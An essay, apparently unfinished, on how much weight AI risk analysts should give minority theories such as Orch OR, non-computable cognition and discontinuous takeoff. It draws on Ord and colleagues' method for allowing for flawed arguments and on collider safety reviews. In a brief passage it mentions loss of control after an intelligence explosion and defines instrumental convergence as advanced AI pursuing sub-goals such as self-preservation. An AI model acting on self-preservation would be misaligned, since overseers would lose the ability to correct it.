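# How much weight AI risk analysis should give to minority scientific theories

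## The question and the three theories at issue

AI risk analysts try to estimate how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm, and how it might do so. They rely heavily on expert judgement because the harms that worry them most have never happened. Their estimates also rest on scientific assumptions that they seldom state: that a brain produces a mind through ordinary signalling between nerve cells, that a good enough computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, and that AI capability will roughly follow its past trend. Each of these assumptions has critics among scientists. A minority theory is one that most relevant experts reject or doubt but some qualified researchers defend. A few such theories, if true, would greatly change estimates of AI risk.

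Suppose a government analyst has to report the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe this century. A natural starting point is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and leaves AI as a capable assistant to human workers. The estimate was 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The analyst expects rapid progress and writes down 10%.

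Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematical physicist, has argued for decades that no computer program can reproduce human understanding. If he is right, AI of the kind in the rapid scenario may never arrive, at least on any familiar sort of computer, and 2% is the better guide. An analyst who leaves Penrose out is in effect giving his theory no chance of being right, on a subject where nobody has a settled explanation. Adopting the theory looks no better, because the analyst would be overruling most computer scientists and neuroscientists and perhaps dismissing a real danger.

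*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the general form of this problem. A risk estimate gives the probability of a catastrophe assuming that the argument behind it is sound, so the overall probability must also account for the chance that the argument is wrong. The paper is mainly concerned with reports that put a risk at something like one in a billion, where the chance of a hidden flaw can easily be much larger than the reported risk. A small doubt about the argument makes far less difference to an estimate of 10%.

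### The three theories

Quantum consciousness is the view that conscious experience depends on quantum effects in the brain. Its best-known version is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, which Penrose developed in the 1990s with the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, place these effects in microtubules, protein cylinders that help give cells their shape. On their account, proteins in the microtubules enter a superposition, a combination of several physical states at once. When the superposition reaches a threshold that depends on gravity, it collapses, and the collapse is a moment of experience. Ordinary computer chips have no such process, so software running on them would seem to feel nothing, even if it produces text describing feelings. The theory would therefore lower the moral risk that people will create AI systems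 capable of suffering and then mistreat them. When Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters in its own right.

Non-computable cognition is the claim that human thought includes steps no computer program can carry out. Penrose's best-known argument for it starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that such a system is consistent, so they must be doing something other than following its rules. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a reply he delivered to Penrose in 2016, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that people guess at consistency by trial and error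 and that a program could do the same. If Penrose is right, machines are less likely to match human thought, which also reduces the dangers that depend on their matching it. Aaronson noted the irony that such scepticism would suggest AI research "can proceed full speed ahead".

Discontinuous takeoff is a jump in AI capability far above the earlier trend, leaving little time to react. The usual explanation for such a jump is a feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Good's term for a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. That could happen without a discontinuity,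 so discontinuous takeoff is the stronger claim. Chan and colleagues think even the acceleration they describe would raise the risk of losing control of AI, because society would have less time to change course and people who no longer do the research would lose the opportunity and skill to find faults in it. With a discontinuity, society would also lose warning, since experience with the systems before the jump might not help predict how the systems after it behave.

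### Credence, conditional risk and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An analyst whose credence in non-computable cognition is 0.02 thinks it about as likely as drawing one particular ball from a bag of fifty. Credences in related theories must be consistent. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, a review of Orch OR, describes the theory as grounded in the hypothesis that consciousness is non-computable. Accepting Orch OR in full therefore means accepting that something in the mind is non-computable, so an analyst's credence in Orch OR should not exceed their credence in non-computable cognition. An analyst can, however, believe that thought goes beyond computation while doubting that microtubules play any part in it.

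Conditional risk is the probability of the harm if a given theory is true, and the baseline estimate is the probability of the harm if the minority theory is false. The analyst's baseline estimate is 10%, and the conditional risk if Penrose is right is about 2%. The gap between them measures how much the theory would matter, which is separate from how likely it is. The relevant experts also differ. A logician or a neuroscientist may be well placed to judge Penrose's argument but have no special insight into how its truth would change the odds of a catastrophe. Averaging over several theories requires both judgements, and a theory's weight is the credence it is given in the average.

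Even a startling theory can make little difference to a risk estimate. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, argue from neuroscience that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, holds that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Neither position depends on Orch OR. An analyst persuaded by these arguments already thinks AI systems are unlikely to be able to suffer, so accepting Orch OR would lower that estimate only slightly. It would lower the estimate far more for an analyst who thinks a computer doing what a brain does would also be conscious.

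Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which theory or model is right, as distinct from uncertainty about the numbers inside one model. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, one of the historical cases that Ord and colleagues discuss, shows the difference. Kelvin calculated from the planet's temperature and its conduction of heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. His range allowed for imprecise measurements but not for radioactive decay, a source of heat that physicists had not yet discovered. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. More careful measurements of the quantities in his model would have narrowed the range around the wrong answer.

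Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, doubts that a single probability can convey this kind of uncertainty. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four could. Someone who had to give a probability of rolling a star might reasonably say one in three, based on the visible faces, but that answer wouldn't show how much of it was guesswork. Lohn considers AI risk to be mostly a matter of ignorance, like the unseen faces, and cites a study in which a sceptical group and a concerned group gave estimates of existential catastrophe that differed by a factor of 250. The objection has some force for minority theories in particular, because the same 2% credence might come from long study of a theory's defects or from dismissing an unfamiliar name.

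One practical difference is that the two credences should respond differently to further inquiry. The standard measure of how far an observation ought to move a credence is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the theory is true than if it is false. Suppose an analyst gives a theory a credence of 2%, and an experiment then produces a result that had a 50% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The Bayes factor is 5. The rule for updating is to multiply the odds by the Bayes factor:

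new odds = old odds × Bayes factor = (2 : 98) × 5 = 10 : 98

Odds of 10 to 98 correspond to a probability of 10/108, or about 9%. Among 1,000 theories that start out equally plausible, of which 20 are true, the result would turn up for about 10 of the true ones and 98 of the false ones, so roughly one in eleven of the theories that pass the test is true. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise the credence to about 34%. A single result that is five times more probable if the theory is false would cut the original 2% to about 0.4%.

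In practice, it is hard to say how probable the result would be if the theory were false. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) reports that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took longer to fall unconscious under an anesthetic, as one would expect if Orch OR were true. How strongly this supports Orch OR depends on how likely the same delay would be if microtubules affect anesthesia in a way that doesn't involve quantum states.

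### What "minority" can mean

People call a theory a minority view for at least three reasons, which differ in how strongly they count as evidence against it. The plainest is that few experts believe it, as with quantum consciousness. Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues asked 166 consciousness researchers at two conferences, in 2018 and 2019, which theories they considered promising (*An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*). Only 14.3% gave a favourable answer for quantum theories, and 53.9% called them not promising. Predictive processing had the most support, at 61.3%. The survey did not define "promising", which is a looser word than "true", so these percentages are not credences. But Wiest, who defends the quantum theory, also acknowledges that scientists have generally thought lasting quantum effects in microtubules extremely implausible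 since the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how quickly such states would break down in the brain.

A theory may also have little support because few experts have examined it. In the survey by Francken and colleagues, microconsciousness theory drew almost the same share of favourable answers as quantum theories, 14.4%, but far more of the remaining answers were neutral. The researchers suggest that respondents knew less about microconsciousness theory. Of two theories with equal support, then, experts may have rejected one and neglected the other. In Field's survey of AI experts, 63% had either never heard of or only heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The respondents least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such concepts. Only about one in ten of the people Field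 contacted replied, so the percentages are rough. Disbelief among people who have not looked at an argument is weak evidence against it, though experts do sometimes pass over a theory because its premises already look bad to them. Counting publications does not solve the problem, because the number of articles on a theory mostly reflects interest in it, as Scientific American cautions about a comparison of theories of consciousness.

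Finally, specialists and outsiders may disagree. Penrose is a mathematical physicist, while many of the researchers who doubt Orch OR specialize in the brain. The common advice is to side with the specialists, and Aaronson does so, declining to challenge an overwhelming consensus in an empirical field outside his expertise. Orch OR makes this advice hard to apply because it combines claims about gravity, quantum mechanics, cell biology and mathematical logic. Hardly anyone specializes in all four, and a poll of neuroscientists would measure opinion on only part of the theory.

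A theory can also be minor in one field and common in another. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at frontier AI companies all reported regular discussions at work about AI systems that improve AI. One doctoral student said that a person who raises the subject in universities risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some company researchers attributed their confidence to having seen the technology improve first-hand, while more sceptical participants pointed out that companies answerable to investors have reason to exaggerate. The interviewees were not a random sample, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the study is better evidence that the divide exists than of its size.

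People may disagree less in their private beliefs than in what they are willing to discuss. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility of AI systems improving themselves in this way. In a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median researcher put the chance that the basic argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct at between 41% and 60%, the same band as in 2016. On those figures, the feedback loop is hardly a minority theory among AI researchers. The narrower claim of an abrupt jump is more open to dispute, including inside the companies. One of the frontier researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues rejected the "all or nothing" picture and expected gradual change.

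## How a small credence changes a risk estimate

An analyst who has a credence in a minority theory, a baseline estimate and a conditional risk can combine them in one line of arithmetic. Call the theory's weight w, the baseline estimate m and the conditional risk r. The theory is false with probability 1 − w, in which case the harm has probability m. It is true with probability w, in which case the harm has probability r. Weighting each risk by the probability of its case and adding the two gives the overall probability, P:

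P = (1 − w)m + wr

The formula rearranges to P = m + w(r − m), so the theory changes the estimate by the gap between the two risks multiplied by the credence in the theory. The government analyst's baseline was 10%, and the risk if Penrose is right was about 2%. With a 2% credence in Penrose's view, the estimate falls to 9.84%, a difference that would change hardly any decisions.

A theory that raises the risk can change the estimate much more than one that lowers it. Suppose the baseline estimate is 0.1% and a theory with a weight of 2% puts the risk at 50%. The estimate rises to about 1.1%, eleven times the baseline, and most of it comes from a theory that the analyst thinks is almost certainly false. Now suppose the baseline is 10% and a theory with the same weight makes the harm impossible. The estimate falls only to 9.8%. Because a probability cannot go below zero, a theory that rules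 out the harm reduces the estimate only by a share equal to the theory's weight, here one fiftieth, while a theory that adds risk can multiply a small estimate many times.

Setting P equal to 2m and solving for w gives the weight at which a theory doubles the estimate:

w = m/(r − m)

With a baseline risk of 0.1% and a conditional risk of 50% if the minority theory is true, a weight of about 0.2%, or one chance in 500, is enough to double the estimate. Halving it takes much more weight. If the theory makes the harm impossible, the estimate P is (1 − w)m, where w is the theory's weight and m is the baseline. P is half of m only when w is 50%, and an analyst who gives the theory that much weight no longer considers it a long shot.

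| Baseline estimate | New estimate: weight 2%, conditional risk 50% | New estimate: weight 2%, conditional risk zero | Weight needed to double the baseline if the conditional risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.0098% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.098% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98% | 2% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 9.8% | 25% |

The formula works the same way whichever theory has more supporters. A convinced follower of Orch OR might put the chance that software on ordinary chips will suffer at zero. But if that person gives a 5% credence to the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and thinks there is a 40% chance of widespread suffering among AI systems if that view is true, their estimate should be 2%.

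### When the argument behind an estimate may be wrong

Ord and colleagues use the same arithmetic for a broader problem. A report gives the probability of a catastrophe, X, on the basis of an argument, A. Strictly, its figure is P(X|A), the probability of X given that A is sound. The probability that matters to the reader is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) corresponds to the baseline estimate, P(not A) to the weight, and P(X|not A) to the conditional risk. But "not A" covers every way the argument could fail, including ways nobody has thought of, so its probability is at least as high as the credence in any one minority theory that would undermine the argument.

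In the main example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader allows only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed, and only a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying those two figures and adding the reported risk gives a total just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same correction applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible, since it has shown only that the probability of catastrophe is zero if its argument is sound.

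The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Because many flawed papers are never retracted, they treat this rate as a lower bound on serious error, though they accept that physics may be more reliable than medicine. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* points out that researchers often dismiss a hypothesis with at best a 1% chance of being correct as not worth pursuing. That is sensible when a mistake would only waste a year, but a 1% chance of error is alarming in an argument meant to rule out the end of the world.

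To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. The theory is the general scientific background, the model applies it to the case at hand, and the calculation produces the number. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The standard here is adequacy, because a false theory may be good enough for the purpose. Newton's physics, for example, is false in detail but accurate enough to calculate many asteroid paths.

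Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the result. In hospital studies, about 1% to 2% of the drug doses given were wrong. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, and Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess.

Ord and colleagues' example of a model failure is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in March 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of lithium-7, which according to Ord and colleagues supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were expert physicists who knew the test was dangerous, so high stakes alone do not guarantee a sound model.

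Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a theory failure, because no physicist of the time knew about radioactive heating. If a geologist left that heating out today, it would be a model failure. If quantum consciousness or non-computable cognition turned out to be true, an AI risk assessment would have a theory failure, because both contradict its background assumptions about minds and machines. Failing to account for a discontinuous takeoff would be closer to a model failure, since two analysts can agree about how AI systems work and still disagree about how abruptly their capabilities will grow.

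### The collider safety reviews

Ord and colleagues tried out their method on particle colliders. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which would smash gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek had commented publicly on a way this might destroy the Earth. He called the disaster "not plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) his comments produced a surge of media inquiries.

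The feared object was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary atoms. A dangerous strangelet would absorb nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions that would all have to hold for this to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to be dangerous, they would have to carry negative charge so as to attract nuclei, and the collider would have to be able to make one. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely.

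Physicists also had evidence from nature, since cosmic rays have struck the Moon at high energy for billions of years without destroying it. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) identified a weakness in this evidence. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon might move at close to the speed of light and break up against other nuclei. RHIC would collide two beams head-on, so a strangelet made there might be almost at rest and survive.

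Dar and colleagues therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From that rate, Dar and colleagues derived an upper bound of about two in a billion on the risk from each year of running RHIC.

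Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound of two in a billion. But 0.3% is the chance of a flaw, not of a disaster, so the gap is less damning than it looks. Flaws would add more than two in a billion to the risk only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, were above about seven in ten million.

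Jaffe and colleagues give a reason to think this chance is low. Others had pointed out a gap in Dar and colleagues' argument. A strangelet might decay after a tiny fraction of a second, too soon for one made in space to reach a star but perhaps late enough for one made on Earth to do damage. Jaffe and colleagues accepted this but replied that the assumptions needed to invalidate the astronomical bounds would not make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. They based their own confidence on the theoretical case, several independent parts of which would have to fail together for RHIC to be dangerous. A flaw in one safety argument weakens the case for safety, but the remaining risk depends on what other reasons there are to expect safety.

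The physicists also made mistakes in describing the risk. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) showed that this does not follow, because if the true risk were as high as their bound, a run of that length would probably destroy the Earth. An early version of the Brookhaven review used the phrase "a comfortable margin of error" for bounds as weak as about one in 10,000. A later version dropped the phrase after Kent objected. Kent added that a bound is not an estimate, since the actual risk is zero if current theory is right.

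Five years after RHIC began running, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified a different kind of flaw. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's long survival would look the same to its inhabitants whether such disasters are rare or common. The survival of other planets and many very old stars resolves most of this problem, because their destruction need not have prevented anyone from observing it. The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

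Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate the risk that an accelerator would trigger vacuum decay. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and if vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that such catastrophes strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. Since nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, they put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion per year.

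Kent replied, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that the correction contained a fundamental error. If disasters destroy planets at a constant rate after they form, a planet's chance of lasting long enough to produce observers does not depend on when it formed, so the rate cannot be inferred from when the Earth formed. The objection is weakest for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space whether or not it held planets yet. Kent also disputed the factor of a thousand, which falls to ten on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review. A safety argument by leading physicists therefore had a gap, and the published correction was soon open to serious challenge, which supports Ord and colleagues' claim that flaws are common even in careful work. However, none of the flaws gave physicists a positive reason to expect a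 disaster.

### Three layers of argument about black holes

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, raised a worry similar to the problem of minority theories in AI. On the standard account, gravity is far too weak for a collider to make a black hole. But in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is much stronger at short distances, and the LHC might make tiny black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, reported that most physicists found these theories fascinating but somewhat unlikely. They still worked out in detail what would follow if such a theory were true.

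Giddings and Mangano first argue that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. Stephen Hawking predicted this, and physicists have since reached the same result by several methods. Giddings and Mangano then suppose that all these derivations are wrong and the black holes are stable. Most would start with an electric charge, because the colliding quarks carry charge. Cosmic rays would have been making charged black holes for billions of years. Matter slows charged objects down, so the Earth or the Sun would have trapped many of these black holes, yet both bodies still exist.

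The danger therefore requires black holes that lose their charge but do not evaporate. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent physics that allows this, since both processes depend on similar quantum principles. If Hawking was wrong because those principles fail, the black holes would probably keep their charge, and the Earth and Sun would then provide evidence of safety.

Most of the paper assumes that this argument fails too. The growth rate of a stable, neutral black hole would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong short-range form to its familiar one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the solar system will last. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs (the dense remains of dead stars) that astronomers know are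 over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls within at least one of them.

Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers part of the uncertainty left by the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the evaporation argument has a 1% chance of failing, the charge argument has a 10% chance of failing if the evaporation argument fails, and the astronomical argument has a 10% chance of failing if both of the others fail. The chance that all three fail is then one in 10,000. Adding arguments helps much less when a single mistake could invalidate all of them.

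Ord and colleagues did not think the safety report on the Large Hadron Collider settled the question of risk. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the report's argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low and called for further analysis by a group with expertise beyond physics.

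The two colliders have since run for years without harm. RHIC made its final collisions in February 2026 (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *A Smashing Success*, 2026), and CERN has switched off the LHC for an upgrade. This record is strong evidence against an annual risk of one in three, but it cannot distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion. It is also limited because no one would have survived a global catastrophe to report it. A safety argument may also need revising for a more powerful machine. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) redid the black hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

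### What the method leaves open

The main weakness of the method is that nobody knows P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the one in a billion example, the thousandfold increase depends on assuming that this chance is one in a thousand. If it is one in a million instead, the total is about two in a billion, only double the reported risk. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest term to estimate. Analysts can sometimes put an upper limit on it by listing what else would have to go wrong. At the LHC, for example, even if all three arguments failed, no harm would follow unless extra dimensions made black holes possible.

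An analyst can estimate risk more easily under a specific minority theory than under a catch-all such as "something is wrong with the argument", which gives almost nothing to reason from. The theory that AI capability will jump suddenly, for example, suggests particular consequences, such as less time to test systems before people rely on them. The estimate of risk if the theory is true is still a judgement, but other people can examine the reasons for it.

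Critics might also object that the method seems to forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can show that doing so has no chance of destroying the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible mechanism for causing a catastrophe, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the expected losses cancel out. This reply works for pencils because we are equally ignorant about how either choice could cause a catastrophe. Colliders and AI are harder cases, because people can describe both mechanisms of harm and ways the research might save lives, and there is no reason to expect these to balance exactly. Some decision theorists would avoid the problem by ignoring extremely small probabilities.

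Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. They suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and that readers should take the reported risk of one in a billion at face value. If there is a 10% chance that the correct figure is one in a million, the weighted average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported risk.

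More uncertainty might raise or lower a middling estimate, but it pushes up an estimate very near zero because almost any alternative figure is higher. It pushes down an estimate near 100% for the same reason. If an analyst thinks catastrophe is 99.9% likely, giving a 2% weight to a theory that puts it at 50% lowers the estimate to 98.9%. The chance of avoiding it rises elevenfold, from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

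### Stated risks in AI are often large

Ord and colleagues suggest that their correction might change a moderately high estimate only from 10% to 10.001%. The expert estimates of 2% and 10% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey are far from tiny, so the reasoning about colliders does not carry over directly. An AI analyst can't make the case simply by observing that the estimate is smaller than the chance of a mistake.

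The chance of a mistake is much larger in AI risk analysis, however. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be reasonable for an argument built on well-tested physics, but forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on guesses about technology and politics decades ahead. Suppose the argument behind a 10% estimate has a 50% chance of being unsound. If the risk is 2% in that case, the overall estimate is 6%. If the risk is 30%, the overall estimate is 20%. Doubt about the argument can change the estimate a great deal, but it gives no general reason to raise it rather than lower it.

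Small credences matter most to people who think AI is very safe. Suppose a sceptical group starts with a risk estimate of 0.1% and a concerned group starts with 25%. These estimates differ by a factor of 250, as do those of the sceptical and concerned groups that Lohn cites. If both groups then give a 2% weight to discontinuous takeoff and agree that it would put the risk at 50%, the sceptics move to 1.1% and the concerned group to 25.5%, so the ratio shrinks to about 23. To stay at 0.1%, the sceptics would have to reject one of those numbers, by arguing either that a sudden jump would be less dangerous or that it deserves far less than a 2% weight.

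The estimated risk can also be tiny when the question is narrow. A developer might conclude that releasing one model has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. A 0.1% credence in a theory that puts that risk at 10% would raise the estimate about elevenfold, but the same theory would barely affect an estimate for the whole century.

A small proportional change in a risk estimate can still mean a large change in expected harm. At a baseline of 10%, giving 2% weight to a theory on which the risk is 50% adds 0.8 percentage points. A catastrophe as defined in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would kill over 800 million people today, so an extra 0.8 points represents more than six million expected deaths. At a baseline of 0.1%, giving the theory the same weight adds almost exactly one point. The theory therefore adds a similar number of expected deaths in both cases, although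 the proportional increases are very different.

### Counting the same theory twice

The formula requires a baseline estimate that assumes the minority theory is false. Experts usually give an overall estimate instead, and that may already include the theory. Suppose an expert's baseline is 0.1% and the expert gives a 2% weight to a theory that puts the risk at 50%. If asked for the overall risk, the expert will say about 1.1%. An analyst who mistakes this for a baseline and adds the theory again will get about 2.1%, nearly double the right answer. When the weight and conditional risk that the expert used are known, the analyst can recover the baseline:

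m = (P − wr)/(1 − w)

Experts seldom report those figures, and the missing information can matter even when the stated risk is high. For example, suppose an expert estimates the risk at 10%. If the expert gave discontinuous takeoff a 10% weight and thought it would put the risk at 50%, the theory accounts for five of the ten percentage points, and the baseline without it is about 5.6%. Adding the theory again at the same weight would wrongly raise the estimate to 14%. If the expert ignored the theory, the baseline is 10%, and 14% is correct.

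Whether an estimate already includes a theory depends partly on how the question was worded. The Forecasting Research Institute's 10% figure assumes rapid progress to AI at least as capable as the best humans. Penrose's view is unlikely to be true under that assumption, so 10% is close to a proper baseline for non-computable cognition. It is a poor baseline for discontinuous takeoff, because experts picturing such rapid progress may well have imagined a sudden jump. Double counting also distorts the estimate more when a theory raises the risk than when it lowers it. An analyst who twice applies a 2% weight to a theory that makes the harm impossible turns 10% into 9.6% instead of 9.8%.

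An analyst can make a similar mistake by including a general allowance for flaws in the argument and then adding a minority theory separately. The theory is one of the ways the argument could be wrong, so its weight should come out of the general allowance. If the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and 2 percentage points of that are for discontinuous takeoff, 3 points remain for all other flaws.

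Analysts can avoid most of these errors by asking each expert for two estimates, one assuming the theory is true and one assuming it is false. This also exposes inconsistencies. The overall estimate cannot be lower than w times r, so an expert who gives a theory 2% credence, estimates a 50% risk if it is true, and reports an overall risk of 0.5% must change at least one of those numbers.

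## What the history of fringe theories says about a starting credence

The formula for adding a minority theory to a risk estimate needs a weight, and the 2% in the examples so far was only an illustration. The record of past minority theories might provide a better figure. If scientists had eventually accepted 3 of every 100 theories that most of their colleagues once rejected, 3% would be a reasonable credence in the next one before anyone studied its details. Forecasters call this kind of frequency a base rate. Calculating it would require deciding which theories to count and which of them succeeded. Continental drift and cold fusion show how hard both decisions are.

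### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. He expanded the case into a book in 1915, and English and French translations in 1924 started an international debate. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026) describes his evidence. Brazil's coastline fits into Africa's, and rock formations on the two sides of the Atlantic line up. Fossils of the same species are found on continents thousands of miles apart, and glaciers once crossed parts of Africa and India that are now far too warm for them. Wegener also cited astronomical measurements that suggested Greenland was moving away from Europe at ten metres a year.

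Most geologists were unconvinced by Wegener's theory of continental drift, and in North America a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists seemed to settle the question. Wegener thought that tidal forces and the Earth's spin pushed the continents through the ocean floor, which his critics considered physically impossible. Some also resented a meteorologist intruding on their field. His critics preferred to explain the matching fossils on separate continents by land bridges that had since sunk, although nobody had independent evidence of them.

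The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, rejects the common explanation that geologists opposed the theory of drift because it lacked a plausible mechanism. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, and that these currents carry the continents. Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, but American opposition did not soften.

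Oreskes argues that American geologists opposed continental drift because of commitments they already had. They believed that good scientists weigh several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to them to have started from his conclusion. Drift also conflicted with their preferred model of how the crust floats on denser rock, which had predicted gravity measurements across the United States very precisely. And it threatened their habit of using present conditions to interpret the past, because if continents moved, a continent's fossils might record a climate it had long since left.

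The two sides had also seen different rocks, because most geologists worked close to home while drift's main supporters tended to have travelled between continents. Alexander du Toit, a South African, for example, went to South America and in 1927 published a detailed comparison of its rock layers with those of southern Africa.

New kinds of evidence settled the question of whether continents move. Rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form, and in the 1950s British geophysicists found directions that made sense only if the continents had moved. In the early 1960s Harry Hess and Robert Dietz proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, realized that because the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, a spreading sea floor should carry parallel stripes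 of rock magnetized in opposite directions. By 1966 data from magnetic surveys of the ocean, which the US Navy had funded for its own purposes, had confirmed this prediction. By 1970 acceptance was nearly total. Direct measurements in the 1980s showed the continents moving at 1.5 to 5 centimetres a year.

Wegener was right that continents move, but his mechanism was wrong and his estimate of Greenland's drift rate was hundreds of times too high. Whether his theory counts as a success depends on how much of it has to be right. A risk estimate should use the credence for the part of a theory that changes the risk. For Orch OR, that part is the claim that ordinary chips cannot be conscious, which could be true even if microtubules have nothing to do with consciousness.

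### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment. Fusion normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. Fleischmann and Pons passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A palladium electrode absorbed the deuterium, and they reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

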